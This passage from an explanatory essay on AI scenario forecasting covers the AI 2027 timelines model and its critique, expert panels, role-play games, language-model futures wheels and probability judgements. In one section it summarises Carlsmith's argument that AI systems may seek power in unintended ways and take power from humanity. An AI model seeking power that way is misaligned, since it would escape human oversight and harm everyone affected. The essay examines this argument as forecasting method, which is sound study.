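The researchers estimated these speed-ups and human-only times by reasoning about what each step might require, not by extrapolating a measured trend. For the 25-fold speed-up, they relied mostly on surveys of AI researchers. Their 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The story's date of December 2027 is compatible with the model, since it falls inside that interval, but it is four months earlier than the model's median estimate.

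| Element of *AI 2027* | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 | Measurement |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months | Extrapolation, with a judgement about which period counts |
| Accelerating or constant doubling | Expert estimate |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Expert estimate |
| Gaps between benchmarks and real work | Mostly expert estimates |
| Speed-ups of 5 to 2,000 times | Expert estimates, partly from surveys |
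| Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Narrative choice, within the range the forecasters thought plausible |
| One leading company, with rivals 3 to 9 months behind | Narrative choice |
| Two endings | Narrative choice |

Kokotajlo and Lifland later recalled that the team first set the date from Kokotajlo's own median forecast and used the finished timelines model mostly as a check. Such a check can show that a date is compatible with the trend, but the agreement between story and model is weaker evidence than if the model had come first.

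### Why the story says 2027 when the medians were later

When the story came out, Lifland's overall median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. These are later than the dates from their models because the forecasters also allowed for other influences, such as geopolitics. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* notes that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting inside a model.

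A footnote on the front page said that the scenario depicts "something like our mode", as a comment quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* recalls. The mode is the single most likely value, while the median has half of the probability on each side. They differ when a distribution is skewed, as in this invented forecast:

| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never |
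|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 22% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| Running total | 10% | 32% | 47% | 57% | 65% | 85% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, but it has a 78% chance of being wrong. The median is 2029, the year the running total passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because an invention can arrive only a little sooner than expected but can be delayed by decades. In Lifland's preferred model, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was December 2028.

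A story has to put the event on some date, and the most likely year is a defensible choice. The scenario also kept its date for a practical reason. By publication, Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028, but it was "too late to rewrite the whole thing to happen a year later", as a member of the team explained in the same discussion. This is a drawback of the method, since every period depends on the ones before it and the writer can't move one date without reworking the rest.

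### The main technical criticism

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the timelines model. One objection was that the accelerating curve makes the time horizon infinite by a fixed date, whatever its starting value. If the first doubling starts in March 2025 and takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, ending in December 2028. Even if the best AI of March 2025 could only do tasks that take 15 nanoseconds, the curve would reach ten years of work within those 45 months, just eight months later than it does from 15 minutes.

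A forecast that depends so little on what AI can do today is hardly an extrapolation. Lifland answers that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lower the probability of acceleration, since the arguments for acceleration are stronger at long horizons. In a May 2025 revision, he made acceleration more probable as horizons grow. That is more sensible, but the forecast then depends heavily on the probabilities he chose by judgement for each horizon.

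titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied an implausible history of AI's effect on research. The main cause was a bug. Suppose AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. The model should have increased only the part above 1, which gives this factor at the halfway point:

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

The code increased the whole factor instead:

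1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

Run backwards, the faulty version falls below 1, as if AI had once slowed research down. The corrected version never does.

Other objections were about presentation. The fitted RE-Bench curve did not feed into the simulation, and a graph the team had shown publicly did not come from the model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third-party response, repeats both points. They matter because readers are likely to treat a curve drawn through data points as evidence. Finally, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, with predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders ranging from within a year to never.

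### What the team changed

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for their corrections. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

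Nine of those 27 months came from the bug that titotal found. The other 18 came from the May revision, which Johnson prompted and which mainly allowed for diminishing returns to research. The team also withdrew one of its arguments for acceleration. In December 2025 it published a new model and added a disclaimer to both supplements that the forecasts rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

The team kept acceleration in its forecast and now thinks that 45% was too low, although its newer models give later dates overall. One argument is that exponential growth would never reach an unlimited time horizon. Another is that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at some of these tasks should improve at the rest. Both arguments are about horizons far beyond the data, so they are little help in estimating when the acceleration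 would begin.

The team and titotal also disagreed about how to use such a model. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theory nor a good test against data. The team replied that the alternative is intuition alone, which is worse than intuition with a model. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the technical criticism but finds titotal too confident about the philosophical conclusions. The corrected model can still support the claim that superhuman coders might arrive soon, and a 30% chance would justify some preparation. But if corrections can move the median by more than two years, the model can't justify dating their arrival to a particular month.

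### What detail adds and what it costs

Kokotajlo's main argument for detail is that having to say what happens next shows writers what they don't know. He wrote in 2021 that the exercise made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". Working out the details can also change a writer's mind. Alexander lists several views he changed while working on the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. For example, he came to think that AI would frighten people with hacking before it did so with bioterrorism.

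Others can also score a dated claim. The 2021 post put American controls on chip exports in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022, so Kokotajlo foresaw the controls but got the date wrong. He also challenged critics to produce a trajectory of their own from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate. The challenge is fair to critics who claim to have known better, but it doesn't address the objection that nobody could have known. titotal wrote a rival scenario, "Slopworld", for a contest the team ran, but said it was not a forecast.

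The main drawback is that readers mistake the one path they see for the whole forecast. The footnote about the mode was on the front page from the start, yet in November 2025 the team added a note there "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that its medians were later than 2027. Readers notice a year in the title more easily than a footnote. A story also can't show a spread of dates, so a reader who wants the team's actual views has to open the supplements. A table of probabilities next to the story would help, as would a second story set at the median date.

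### A scenario that recommends a course

In July 2026 the same organisation, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a different purpose. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that it shows what they think should happen, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, called "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. Companies make all AI research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040.

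They still wrote it in detail because they think most AI policy proposals fail "scenario scrutiny". Someone who tries to write a plausible story in which a proposal succeeds often finds the proposal is less likely to work, or has worse side effects, than it seemed. They contrast Plan A with four alternatives, which represent the main ways the United States could respond.

*AI 2040* is harder to score than *AI 2027*. It recommends the agreement rather than predicting it, so the agreement's absence in 2029 would not be a forecasting error. It does predict the agreement's effects, but nobody can test those predictions unless something like the agreement happens. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement, but the authors say they needed a concrete timeline and are unsure how much time remains.

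Kokotajlo's 2021 warning about stories that work towards an ending applies here, since the authors chose the outcome they wanted. The plan's weak point is that the actors might not do what it needs. One commenter on the announcement praised the detail but said that the political assumptions were not explicit. He thought the authors had assumed that by 2028 political leaders would see AI much as AI safety researchers do, and he asked why no government in the scenario simply takes over the AI companies. A forecaster has to answer such questions too, but they matter more for a recommendation, because a plan that no government would adopt is of little use.

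### Checking a dated trajectory

A reader can start by marking every claim that has both a date and an observable result, because a text made up mainly of claims that are hard to score can seem accurate whatever happens. In *AI 2027*, the best AI agents of mid-2025 cost hundreds of dollars a month, which anyone could check against a price list. The agents are also impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which is much harder to score.

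The author should give a source for every number and say whether it is a measurement, an extrapolation, an estimate or a choice. For an important estimate, it helps to substitute someone else's. In Lifland's preferred model, his own estimates gave a median of 2028, while FutureSearch's gave 2032. Showing both dates is more informative than giving either one more precisely.

The writer can next check whether the story branches at an event readers can watch for, as the paired endings from the Centre for Future Generations do. The two endings of *AI 2027* show different reactions to the same fast progress. Neither shows superhuman coders arriving in 2030, Lifland's overall median, so readers who want to prepare for slower progress have to write that branch themselves.

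Finally, the author should say in advance what would change their mind. Suppose a superhuman coder must arrive by March 2027 and needs a time horizon of 240 hours at 80% success, as Jurkovic estimated. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the horizon would have to reach nearly 8 hours by March 2026 if the doubling time is constant, or about 3.3 hours if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. An author could have published both figures with the story and promised to move the date if measurements fell short. The team instead reviews its predictions afterwards. Its most recent review, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), estimates that events are moving about 70–90% as fast as in the story. Regular reviews are valuable, but without a threshold set in advance, the team can decide how much a miss matters after seeing it.

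## Getting material from experts, role-play and language models

Every method described so far can only use events and consequences that somebody has thought of. Writers can get more of these from experts, role-players and language models. Each source tends to miss different things, so the choice of source affects which risks the scenarios include.

### Asking experts separately before they meet

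A workshop on AI risk needs people who know different parts of the causal chain, including some who know little about AI. For the four-agency story, the organiser could invite someone who reads a public security inbox, someone who investigates incidents at an AI company, an official who has briefed a minister, and a hospital planner who relies on government statistics. Only the planner is likely to know whether a month without those statistics would do much harm.

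Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) compares the main ways of generating ideas about the future of AI. Experts from several disciplines give a fuller picture than experts from one, but such groups are prone to groupthink and conservatism. If the topic or the guest list is too narrow, the group gets a partial view, and if either is too broad, the exercise becomes unmanageable. Avin also warns that governments gathering expert advice tend to avoid the most uncertain or disputed areas, which may need the most attention.

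The format affects what people contribute. Barnett and colleagues cite complaints from earlier research that workshops take a lot of time and that some participants contribute far more than others, while people interviewed separately can't learn much from one another.

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is a compromise. Panel members first answer the same questions alone. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and asks whether anyone wants to revise their answers. This can continue for several rounds. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a junior member can contradict a senior one without embarrassment.

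In an invented example, a panel of twelve estimates how long a government agency would take to read a warning sent to a public email address. Ten members say one to three days. The other two say at least three weeks, because they have worked at small agencies where one person reads the inbox and nobody takes over during holidays. The median is at most three days, so a report that gives only the median leaves out the most useful answer. In the four-agency story, the third agency's three-week delay was marked as an invention, but the two members' experience would make it an inference.

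Forecasters who run a Delphi panel usually hope the answers will converge. A scenario writer should care more about the reasons behind the outliers and record them even if nobody else accepts them. A vote, such as the one the Government Office for Science held among its experts, preserves minority views poorly. The organiser can instead ask each dissenter to describe a chain of events that would prove the majority wrong.

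Neither format helps much if all the experts share the same blind spot. As Avin points out, every estimate in a survey could be flawed in the same way. Inviting laypeople can help, but they may need some background first. In a study of public views on machine learning, the Royal Society compared poll results with the views of focus groups that had discussed the questions in depth with experts.

### Making people react instead of predicting reactions

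Experts in a workshop say how other people would behave, whereas participants in a role-play have to decide what to do themselves, often against opponents with different goals. Avin's survey concluded that realistic role-plays about the future of AI were scarce and deserved more attention. That conclusion led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act for governments and AI companies. Avin and two colleagues described the game in a 2020 paper. Such exercises have become more common since the survey, and the team behind *AI 2027* alone ran about 25.

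A government could turn the four-agency story into a game with five teams: the developer, two of the agencies, the minister's office and a newspaper. Each team gets a goal and some private information. For example, the developer knows about all four intrusions, while each agency knows only what it has noticed. Each turn covers one week. The teams write down what they want to do, some of it in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. If the developer emails a public address, the facilitator decides whether anyone reads the message, using a fixed rule, personal judgement or a roll of the dice. The teams then learn the results they could see, and the next turn begins.

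The game might reveal reactions that the story left out. The newspaper team could call every agency in the first week, so the minister hears about the intrusions from a journalist. The developer's team might then stop sharing details because it fears publicity. A writer working alone could have thought of either step, but motives are easier to notice when someone in the room is acting on them.

Role-play also misses the decisions of any organisation that the designer left out. Avin warns that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail the discussion, and that the results depend strongly on the participants' expertise and the facilitator's skill. Players may also take bigger risks than real officials would, since they can't lose a job or an election if the game goes badly.

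How often a game ends a certain way is not the probability of that outcome in the real world. If seven out of ten sessions end with the government closing its statistics portals, that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance of this happening. The designer chose the starting position, the facilitator decided which actions worked, and the players weren't the people who would make the real decisions. Running a thousand more sessions would give a more precise estimate of how the game tends to end, but it wouldn't correct these differences from the real world.

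Computer games have a similar limitation. Avin mentions an add-on for the strategy game *Civilization V* in which players can win by building a superintelligence but risk a catastrophe if it is unsafe. Players can try many strategies, but only with the actions and consequences that the designers programmed. With a human facilitator, a player can at least propose something nobody planned for.

Scenario writers can still use what happened in a session. They should record each decision, what the player knew at the time and the reason the player gave, then check whether a real organisation would have the same information and incentives. If it would, the decision can become a step in a scenario, however the session ended.

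### Language models and the futures wheel

Language models can produce far more suggestions than a workshop, at little cost. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) tested how good those suggestions are by having a model fill in futures wheels, diagrams that arrange an event's consequences in rings. The wheels covered four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying.

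Each wheel had six simulated participants, called "agents". All six were copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, each instructed to take a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. They listed direct consequences, then second-order ones, then consequences for society as a whole, without seeing one another's answers. The researchers then used language models to separate risks from benefits and remove duplicates.

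They ran this process 30 times for each use. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot, and these were reduced to 27 and 47 distinct risks. The assigned attitudes mattered, because in a pilot without them more than 90% of the final consequences were risks.

For comparison, 42 experts in relevant fields and 42 laypeople filled in futures wheels individually. Of these 84 people, 48 worked without AI and 36 could ask a model for suggestions. Other experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. The appendix gives these averages for three of the uses, in the order toy, griefbot, assisted-dying app:

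| Rating | Simulated agents | People alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that the risk is systemic | 86%, 78%, 78% | 68%, 52%, 63% | 54%, 66%, 63% |
| Likelihood (1 to 5) | 3.8, 3.7, 3.8 | 3.7, 3.1, 3.8 | 3.5, 3.8, 3.7 |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.7, 3.7, 3.8 | 3.4, 3.4, 3.5 | 3.3, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Novelty (1 to 5) | 2.9, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.1, 2.8, 3.0 | 2.8, 2.9, 2.8 |
| Reader must learn a lot first (1 to 5) | 3.6, 3.6, 3.7 | 2.5, 2.8, 3.0 | 2.9, 3.2, 3.4 |

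A systemic risk here is roughly one that could affect a whole society or international markets. The agents' risks were more often systemic and somewhat more severe than those of people working alone, but they were no more novel and were harder to understand. According to the abstract, raters found the experts' risks more likely than the agents'. The appendix, which doesn't separate experts from laypeople, shows no such pattern.

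Experts with AI help listed more risks than those working alone, 23 versus 10 for the toy and 32 versus 7 for the assisted-dying app. AI help didn't consistently make the risks more systemic, though. Each total came from only six experts, so one talkative participant could change it.

The agents' clearest advantage was on systemic risks, but this is partly a result of the study's design. Their instructions for the last round defined a systemic consequence, based on European Union rules, and the raters used much the same definition, so the agents had good guidance on what would count. Some of the difference could also come from the raters, because 170 experts rated the agents' risks and a different 120 rated the people's.

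Because the participants worked alone, the study doesn't show how the agents compare with an expert workshop, where people can build on one another's ideas. It also tested only four uses, all forms of personal support. Its main results come from one small model that was far behind the best by 2026. A trial of GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run, but the researchers chose the smaller model because it was much cheaper and faster.

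### What specialists rejected and added

The researchers also interviewed seven specialists in fields such as child–computer interaction, grief technology and bioethics. They call them "domain leaders", although four were doctoral candidates. The specialists judged about 75% of the agents' risks to be systemic, compared with 93% in the larger group of raters.

The specialists' reasons for rejecting risks are more useful than the percentages. One dismissed data breaches as a risk of the griefbot because they happen "with anything with AI". Another doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse. Both objections concern what causes the harm, and a scenario writer needs to answer them before using either consequence in a story.

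The specialists also added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and whether the school or the police would hear about it. Others suggested that griefbots could take over arranging funerals, or that an assisted-dying app could create a grey market in medicines. A writer can build a scenario from any of these, because each identifies who does what and which existing safeguard might fail. The agents' lists are full of phrases such as "increased social fragmentation", which describe an outcome but not how it would come about.

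Laypeople mostly wrote about harm to individuals. For the griefbot, they worried about making worse decisions, distorting their memories of the dead person and losing touch with the world. Raters might not call these effects systemic, but they could add up to a wider problem if millions of people used the product. Fröhling and colleagues therefore recommend starting from people's everyday experience and working up to the effects on society.

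### How practitioners use AI

In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* reports that two-thirds already used AI in their work. Most used it for early research, such as summarising material, scanning for signs of change and grouping what they found. Asked about its benefits, 39% named saving time, but only 12% named ideas and creativity and 10% scenario development.

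Many respondents found the output shallow or derivative. They also worried that models rely too heavily on English-language and Western sources, which can hide early signs of change elsewhere. Checking the output can use up the time that AI saves, and some feared that practitioners would lose their own skill at noticing patterns. The survey measures opinions rather than the quality of scenarios, and models have improved greatly since mid-2025. Still, the survey and the futures wheel study both suggest that AI is more useful for exploring widely than for judging what it finds.

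### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using models to produce a long list and people to decide what belongs in a scenario. Pérez-Ortiz's position paper *From Prediction to Foresight* (2024) also argues that AI should support policymakers' judgement rather than replace it, but doesn't test the claim.

People should probably write their own lists before they see the model's. Fröhling and colleagues warn that AI suggestions may pull people towards patterns in the training data and narrow their thinking. Pérez-Ortiz cites some evidence to the contrary, from research in which forecasters became 23% more accurate with help from a language model and their forecasts remained as diverse. But estimating the chance of a given event is a different task from thinking of new events, and writing a list first takes little effort.

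The model can then extend the list, and specialists can remove any consequence whose cause they can't explain. Laypeople can say how the rest would affect them. Role-play takes the most effort, so it is best kept for points where the story depends on how several parties respond to one another. No study has tested this whole sequence, but each step uses a source for something it appears to do well.

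### When models return familiar plots

Language models learn from what people have written, so they tend to repeat common views and well-known stories. Fröhling and colleagues describe the risks that models find as "reconfigurations of what has already been anticipated". The problem may be worse when a writer asks for a story instead of a list. Avin notes that fiction about AI favours extremes because it has to entertain, and favours robots because they are easier to picture than software. A model that has learned from such fiction may well favour them too.

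The agents' results in the futures wheel study were repetitive. Their lists for all four products include damage to social cohesion and a loss of trust in some institution or service. The mix of topics hardly changed from run to run, and the number of new risks began to level off after about 20 runs. By then the model had few new answers left to the same prompt, but the list was still incomplete. None of the agents' risks concerned the environment, for example. The 84 participants missed the subject too, and only a specialist mentioned the waste from discarded toys.

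More varied instructions may help. The researchers suggest asking for neglected categories by name and giving the agents different professions, not just different attitudes. A writer can also start the wheel from a documented event, such as the nine-day delay before news of the Medicare breach reached the Prime Minister's office, because a specific starting point leaves less room for generic answers.

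A writer can spot a familiar plot by replacing the technology in a sentence with a different one and checking whether the sentence still works. "Trust in educational institutions collapses widely" comes from the list for the toy, but it would fit an essay-writing program or a school's facial recognition system just as well. The writer should either find a cause specific to the toy or drop the claim. The risk that a child tells only the toy about abuse is specific, because it depends on the child confiding in something that has no duty to tell anyone.

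## Testing plausibility and deciding whether to attach probabilities

A scenario with a specific cause is easier to check, and someone should check it before anyone relies on it. A scenario that passes every check may still be very unlikely, and scenario writers have long disagreed about whether to state how likely a scenario is.

### Five tests for a draft

At the invented software firm, agents take on day-long tasks, reviewers fall behind and stop checking the changes, a fault reaches customers, and the firm's insurer insists on a return to human approval. Suppose the writer has fitted all this into six months and added a shortage of computing power.

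| Test | Problem in the draft | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Do the assumptions fit together? | Agents produce more changes than people can read, yet computing power is scarce. | The shortage begins only after the firm has dismissed half its reviewers. |
| Does every step have a cause? | Reviewers who fall behind would normally leave a queue. Nothing explains why unread changes go live. | A manager lets changes through automatically after 24 hours. |
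| Does each actor have a reason to act? | The insurer changes its terms over a fault that may have cost it nothing. | The firm compensates its customers and claims the cost from the insurer. |
| Does the timing fit known limits? | The insurer reacts within weeks, but the policy renews once a year. | The policy comes up for renewal soon after the claim. |
| Where would a hostile reader expect a break? | Customers complain on the first day, and the firm restores review by itself. | Each payment is only a few cents wrong, so nobody notices for months. |

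Fixing one problem in a scenario can create another, so the writer has to run the tests again after each change. For example, if nobody in the revised scenario notices the fault for months, a six-month timeline is too short for the whole story.

Carpenter and colleagues include the second test in their formal definition of a catastrophe scenario. The scenario is a chain of events in which each link between two events needs an actor and an action, the actor takes part in both events, and no relevant event between them is missing. They also define a stricter kind of scenario, in which the loss depends on an earlier action and a different action would have prevented it. In the repaired draft, that action is the manager's 24-hour rule. A story without such an action can still be plausible, but it is of little use to anyone who wants to prevent the outcome.

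Two further tests come from writing about alternative histories. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, say that a scenario should change as little as possible about the expected course of technology, and that its actors should do only what existing political and organisational capabilities allow. For example, they object to stories in which an adversary adopts AI completely and without mistakes. The organisational test still looks sound, because real use of AI has lagged behind test results, but the technological one looks too strict, because in 2020 it would have counted against most stories featuring the AI agents of 2026. Writers can include a technological jump if they give a cause for it.

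People tend to find a scenario plausible when it matches what they already know, so asking a hostile reader "Is this plausible?" mainly tests whether the story is familiar. A better question is which link is most likely to break and what would happen instead. The reader should name a fact, rule or incentive that the link contradicts. If the reader can't name one, the objection may only be that the story feels strange. Otherwise, the reader's alternative may deserve its own scenario.

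### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. With twenty such steps, it is about 0.12. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily overlook how much less likely the whole sequence is.

People make the conjunction error when they judge a story with an extra condition to be more probable than the same story without it. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested for it in 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

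One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of its estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year, and its geometric mean was 0.47%. The suspension alone must be at least as probable as the suspension and an invasion together, yet the combination received more than three times the probability. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which received 0.22% on its own and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

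In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman explained that an invasion supplies a believable cause, so people partly judge how well the cause fits the effect. Montgomery and Nelson conclude from this that an AI scenario will seem more likely the more events it contains and the more vivid they are.

The experiment can also be read more charitably. The two groups were different people, so nobody gave contradictory answers. Some forecasters in the first group may not have thought of Poland, and the longer question may have reminded the second group of a real possibility. The two averages can't both be right, but the lower one could be wrong. Detail can therefore inflate an estimate or correct one that overlooked a possibility, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

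The wording of a question also affects how often people make mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. The error rate was 31% among students who first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, 25% among those who gave counts out of 100 men instead of percentages, and 11% with both changes.

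A scenario team can use both changes. It could ask reviewers to imagine 100 similar software firms and estimate how many would let unread changes go live, then how many of those firms would have a serious fault. The experiment did not test ten-step scenarios, so the improvement might be smaller, but the method takes almost no effort.

### When multiplying steps gives too low a number

Multiplication can also mislead in the other direction. A well-known dispute about this concerns a report of April 2021 by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on whether AI that seeks power could cause an existential catastrophe. A short version of his argument has three premises:

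1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power.
2. It will be much harder to build such systems safely than to build ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use.
3. Systems of the second kind will take power from humanity on a catastrophic scale.

Carlsmith's estimates for the three premises multiply to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Much of the gap reflects different views about AI. But Soares also argued that breaking a claim into many stages tends to lower the final estimate, which he called the "multi-stage fallacy". Someone who is unsure and answers 50% at every stage gets 12.5%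 with three stages and about 1.6% with six, even though the claim is the same.

One reason is that people underestimate how much the steps depend on one another. Suppose a failure in a software firm needs three lapses: staff skip a review, they ignore a warning, and they delay a repair. Half of all firms are careless, with a 90% chance of each lapse, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. Each lapse then has an average chance of 50%, so someone who treats them as independent gets 12.5%. The correct answer is:

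½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365

A firm that has already skipped a review is probably careless, so the chance of the second lapse rises to 82% and of the third to 89%. The multiplication rule is still valid, but it needs these conditional probabilities. They are hard to estimate because the analyst has to imagine being surprised by the first step and then rethink everything else. Soares similarly argues that if the first stages of a forecast happen as described, the forecaster probably understood something, and the later stages deserve more confidence.

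The other reason is that a story usually describes only one way to reach its outcome. If a payment failure can happen by ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance of the failure is 20%. A story about one of those routes would correctly be given 2%, but that figure would greatly understate the chance of the failure. Anyone who asks for a probability should therefore say whether it is for this exact story, for stories of this type, or for the outcome by any route.

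Carlsmith replied that some claims do need several things to happen together. His example was being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for his own argument, and that routes outside them didn't account for most of the risk. If a hidden factor links the steps, such as the firms' carelessness in the example above, he recommended making it a separate premise.

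Soares agreed that some outcomes require several things to happen together, but said that survival might be one of those outcomes. If humanity has to succeed at several things to survive, multiplying the chances of each makes survival look unlikely. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether humanity needs to succeed at all of them. Their exchange suggests that forecasters can check their work by estimating the chance of the bad outcome step by step, then separately estimating the chance of avoiding it in the same way. If the two estimates don't add up to 100%, at least one is wrong. The size of the gap is a rough sign of how much the result depends on the framing.

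### Whether to attach probabilities

Shell's planners left probabilities out of their scenarios, and many writers still do, partly to avoid false precision. Montgomery and Nelson quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. He later called the statement "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers. An expert in a new field may have no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

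A second reason is that people round small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. For such cases, Montgomery and Nelson recommend the sociologist Lee Clarke's "possibilistic" thinking, which means asking how bad an event would be and what would lead to it. A 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, "Dark Winter", showed that hospitals could not handle a surge of patients, which was worth knowing however likely or unlikely an attack was.

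The main argument for attaching probabilities is that users will supply their own anyway. Montgomery and Nelson, though sympathetic to possibilistic thinking, accept that leaving out the numbers doesn't stop decision-makers from treating some scenarios as more likely than others. The mix of scenarios in a set can also suggest how likely each kind is. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

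Climate researchers have had the same dispute. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emission scenarios without saying which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers needed probabilities and would otherwise guess them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that the social and economic choices behind emissions can't be assigned probabilities the way repeated physical events can.

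Later experience supports Schneider's prediction about users. RCP8.5, a pathway published about ten years later, describes very high emissions in a world without climate policy. Its developers placed it near the top of the range in earlier research, but many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", and readers took that to mean the most likely future. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting it that way, partly because it would require a huge increase in coal use. Defenders replied that total emissions up to then had stayed close to the pathway. The label caused much of the confusion, since "business as usual" can mean "no new policy" or "what we expect". A sentence stating which one the developers meant would have helped, even without a probability.

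Attaching a probability to a scenario doesn't guarantee that people will use it sensibly either. Under the "one percent doctrine", American officials were to treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as if it were certain. Montgomery and Nelson link this to the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes.

Whether a scenario needs probabilities depends on the decision it informs. Deciding on a cheap safeguard, like the central reporting office, may not require them. But choosing which risks to spend a limited budget on implies some view of the odds, so it is better to state that view where others can challenge it.

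Often, a decision depends only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a reporting office costs $5 million a year and would prevent a loss of $500 million. It is worth its cost if the yearly chance of that loss is above 1%. An official who thinks the chance is 3% and one who thinks it is 20% can both approve the office without settling their disagreement. A third who thinks it is 0.2% would oppose it, and the three can then focus their argument on whether the chance is above 1%.

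Broad categories are another compromise. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points to the British National Risk Register, which sorts very different threats into bands for likelihood and impact. Bands suit a scenario set better than exact percentages, provided the writer also assigns a band to "none of these". Five stories about 2030 don't cover every possible future, so their probabilities should add up to less than 100%.

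### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write accounts of AI catastrophes and another estimate their probability and cost, an approach they call "dark speculation." They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. In their model, events can move only from unimagined to imagined to observed, because they assume that people record what they imagine and never forget it.

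In each round, an agency such as a public body or an insurer gives one imagined scenario to underwriters, who price risks for a living. The underwriters assess it and also update their figures for real catastrophes. The agency combines their estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and starts another round. The results leave out events that have neither happened nor been imagined.

X(t) is again the total loss up to time t. If events of one kind occur at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected total is:

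E[X(t)] = λ × ξ × t

With several kinds of event, the analyst works out this figure for each and adds the results. In an invented example, writers have described three kinds of AI catastrophe, none of which has happened:

| Catastrophe | Estimated rate per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | $10 billion | $0.10 billion |
| B | 0.005 | $50 billion | $0.25 billion |
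| C | 0.002 | $200 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Total | 0.017 | | $0.75 billion |

An analyst who uses only history estimates this $0.75 billion as zero. Waiting longer would correct the error very slowly, because at these rates there is an 84% chance that none of the three events occurs in ten years. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who informally accounts for some imagined risks. If that analyst captures a fifth of each risk, the estimate is still $0.6 billion too low.

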